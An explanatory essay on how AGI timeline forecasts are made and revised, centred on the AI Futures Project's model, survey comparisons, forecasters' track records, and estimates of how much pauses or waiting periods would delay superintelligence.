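In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used the same model to forecast the arrival of AGI, but their dates were four years apart. AGI here has a strict meaning, AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Kokotajlo gave it an even chance of arriving by December 2030 and Lifland by January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They disagreed about which numbers to put into the model and how far to trust its output.

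### From a trend to a date

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a three-stage model. The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The forecasters date this by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, to the length they think an automated coder needs. They require an 80 per cent success rate instead of METR's usual 50 per cent. They then adjust the trend for slower growth in computing power and for AI's help with AI research.

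The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. A laboratory has limited computing power for experiments, so reaching this point requires "research taste" as well as faster coding. Research taste is the ability to choose good directions, select informative experiments and learn from the results. This stage is short if AI already has good research taste when it takes over coding.

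In the third stage, AI does all the research and may become superintelligent. The group defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades and superintelligence has to wait for more computing power. With Lifland's median inputs of December 2025, each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last if only taste were improving, which corresponds to returns to software research below 1. The doublings became shorter in 38 per cent of simulations.

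### The inputs that move the date most

A simplified version of the first stage shows how sensitive the date is. The best models reached an 80 per cent time horizon of three hours in April 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double a little more than nine times.

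| Time per doubling | Horizon needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 working year | Mid-2029 |
| 4 months | 3 working years | Late 2029 |
| 5.5 months | 1 working year | Summer 2030 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | 1 working year | Spring 2028 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% more each time | 1 working year | Early 2031 |

Kokotajlo moved between several of these values in one revision. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months.

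The hardest input to estimate is whether doublings get easier. The group expects them to, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend would never reach. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that this input alone, one of 33 in the group's model, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative is easier to understand because it has only eight inputs, but that does not make the future easier to predict.

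Partly for this reason, the forecasters changed their method in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

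Forecasts based on uplift have a clearer end point than those based on time horizons, but their starting point is disputed. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of the results in a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift. Starting from that value would move the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average, which would move the date to autumn 2027. Such self-reports may be unreliable, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

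Newer measurements can also change a model's date even if its equations stay the same. When Davidson built his model of takeoff, it gave a date of 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Nineteen months of revisions

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions in unusual detail. The dates below are medians for AGI in the strict sense, except in the last row.

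| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A corrected model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the group) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the group) | METR's study of Anthropic |

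The January 2026 forecasts gave later dates more because the model had been corrected than because of news about AI. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an automated coder, in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The forecasters had overlooked diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated how much weaker AI systems would help. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need, which the forecasters had left out, added about a year. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about another year, as did changes to the remaining inputs.

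In November the dates moved much further in the other direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimates for Anthropic, which imply that AI had sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. Kokotajlo had previously thought there was an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now the whole group thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

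One of the group's methods discarded every simulation that did not match the figure of 1.7. The remaining simulations had a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Discarding simulations is a reasonable way to learn from a measurement if the model is sound, but when nearly all of them conflict with an observation, the model itself may be wrong, and the few that fit may do so for the wrong reasons. The group suspected this too but could not establish what had gone wrong. Its simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

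The measurement is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. It tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the increase to AI, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to between 1.24 and 2.6 times the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the revision but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 per cent. He worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks that many were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months, in which case part of the sudden change reflects their earlier neglect of those reports.

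The group has also compared events with its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the speed that *AI 2027* predicted, and by August they had raised this estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Some measures were ahead of the scenario, however. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, and the research speed-up of 1.7 came about five months early. A forecaster who watched the overall average would therefore have expected AGI later than the scenario did, while one who watched revenue or the speed of research would have expected it earlier.

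### Who is asked

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave much later dates in the survey published in June 2026. Assuming the milestone comes this century, the median forecast was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May and defined the milestone as AI surpassing the top tenth of professionals at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

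That is close to the event Kokotajlo and Lifland were forecasting, and in some respects easier. They had just given dates of about 2029 and 2033, so the forecasts still differ by roughly two decades even with similar definitions.

The assumption that the milestone comes this century makes the panel's dates look earlier than they otherwise would. Someone who gives AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and an 80 per cent chance by 2100 has a median of 2050 on that assumption, because 40 is half of 80. Without the assumption, their median is later than 2050.

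A median also hides how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. Replacing some of the experts with equally qualified others could therefore change the median noticeably.

People who expect AGI soon have a stronger reason to forecast AI for a living, so professional AI forecasters are not a random sample. In 2021 Lifland discounted the views of people in AI safety for this reason, and his own median forecast was 2060. By mid-2024 it was 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why he made the last change, from 2038 to 2035, but thinks it was partly because he had spent a lot of time with people who expected AGI sooner. They may have given him good arguments, but if he also absorbed their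 confidence, his forecast was not fully independent evidence.

*The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, shows how large such differences between groups can be. Of the company's staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. Anthropic polled both groups in August, and they largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about future progress. The staff may know more about unreleased models, but they also chose to work at a company whose leaders expect rapid progress, and those who responded may differ from those who did not.

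### How the question is put

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers expected to wait twice as long for machines that can do every task when asked for the probability by a given year as when asked for the year at a given probability. Anthropic asked about a fixed year and the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median date, which is another reason their results are not directly comparable.

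For an early report, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panel members to predict what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best fit. The report wrongly presented these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. If every member were certain that progress would fall halfway between moderate and rapid, and that the panel would split evenly between the two, the answer for "rapid" would be 50 per cent even though nobody doubted what would happen. The institute corrected the report after a reader pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

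Single dates cause confusion too, because they can be either medians or most likely years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47 per cent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because that is when the total first passes 50 per cent. Forecasts of AGI often have this shape, since AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take a very long time.

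Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the year they then thought most likely, and later added a note that their medians were somewhat later. When the group released its new model at the end of 2025, *The Guardian* and other newspapers measured the change in Kokotajlo's forecast incorrectly. They compared the old most likely year with a result that the new model produced from median inputs, and they treated Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo did move his date later, by about two and a half years.

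### What company heads gain from near dates

The heads of AI companies generally give earlier dates than academics do. They have obvious reasons to, because a company that seems close to AGI can raise money and recruit staff more easily. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic warned of recursive self-improvement within two years, and called for a slowdown or pause, days after it reportedly filed confidentially to go public. The expected valuation was close to a trillion dollars.

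However, some company heads ask for limits that would disadvantage their own companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype, and argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. After a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face in July, Altman said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had paused its own training because of the breach. Some OpenAI researchers, who have less to gain from publicity than the company does, signed a petition for a slower pace.

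A company's call for limits on AI is only partly convincing as evidence that its forecasts are sincere. A limit that applies equally to every company does the leader little harm and may protect its lead, so a company can ask for one and still benefit from the impression that its technology is powerful. Pausing its own training is better evidence of sincerity. But whether a forecaster is sincere or self-interested doesn't determine whether the forecast date is accurate.

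It is also hard to judge company heads' forecasts when they give a date without a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* observes that some of Anthropic's statements about very powerful AI by early 2027 sound like a chance of more than 50 per cent, while others sound less confident. If no such AI exists by then, that will count against a forecast of more than 50 per cent, but only slightly against one of 20 per cent.

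### How past forecasts have done

The fairest way to judge forecasters, whether or not they have a stake in the outcome, is by their record. In October 2026, Todd, who forecasts AI progress himself, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company heads had slightly overestimated it. By his estimate, when a company head expected something within six months, readers would have done well to assume it would take six to 18 months.

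He openly acknowledges his mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had scored 94 per cent by September. He also gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve such a problem, for example a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after the survey. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the prize problems by 2040.

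A tally by the AI Forecast Ledger (2026) appears to contradict Todd. By September 2026 the Ledger had settled five well-known predictions and judged only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The predictions it judged wrong include Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code by then. The success rate means little because it rests on only five predictions, chosen for their prominence. The Ledger also uses a different standard from Todd's, since it counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a failure. Amodei's prediction may have come close to being fulfilled that late, as AI was making 91 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind by September 2026, though that is one company.

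Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate after eighteen months of it. If AI had stalled in 2025, superforecasters would have been more accurate than company heads. The results are still good evidence that disinterested forecasters were too cautious about AI in this period, but they are weaker evidence about who will be right over twenty years.

Someone can predict test scores accurately and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But someone who considers the tests a poor guide to AGI could expect rapid gains on them and still think AGI is far away. Epoch AI identifies this view of the tests as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI start-up.

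Older predictions cannot yet settle the disagreement. In 1993, Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and four years of the window remain. If AGI arrives when the AI Futures Project now expects, Vinge will have been right more than thirty years in advance. If the Forecasting Research Institute's median is closer, he will probably have been about twenty years too early. Success would be less impressive than it sounds, because the window was 25 years wide and he attached no probability to it.

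Other early forecasters compared computers with the brain. In 1988 Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach the human level by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given an even chance of reaching that level by 2028. It is too early to call these forecasts good, since only Moravec's first date has passed, and it was wrong. The AI Futures Project considers the record surprisingly good because the dates look much more sensible today than most people would have found them at the time, but von Foerster's population curve also looked good for decades before it failed.

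### How much a deliberate delay changes the date

Forecasters can agree about the technology and still give different dates because they expect different policies. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically possible. Someone who shares its view of the technology but expects governments to impose a five-year pause should give a date about five years later. Surveys rarely separate expectations about the technology from expectations about policy.

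Anthropic recently delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

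*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both descriptions can be correct, because six weeks is a large part of one company's lead over its rivals, but the company continues its research during the delay and can make up much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A reader of StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it further.

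Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimated how waiting would affect two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much waiting would delay superintelligence.

| Wait before each new model may do AI research | Superhuman AI researcher | AGI in the strict sense | Superintelligence |
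|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | – |

The delay grows from one milestone to the next because each new model has to wait before it can help with the following one. Researchers can keep using the best model already approved, which is only slightly behind, so the delay does not grow faster. Gould and Bostock conclude that such waiting periods would not provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. All these figures depend on a model that did not predict November's evidence, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting how many days each would gain.

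Changing the date by much more would require much stronger measures. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. Its members can call for 2040 while expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 because 2040 is their goal, while 2027 is their forecast if nobody slows down.
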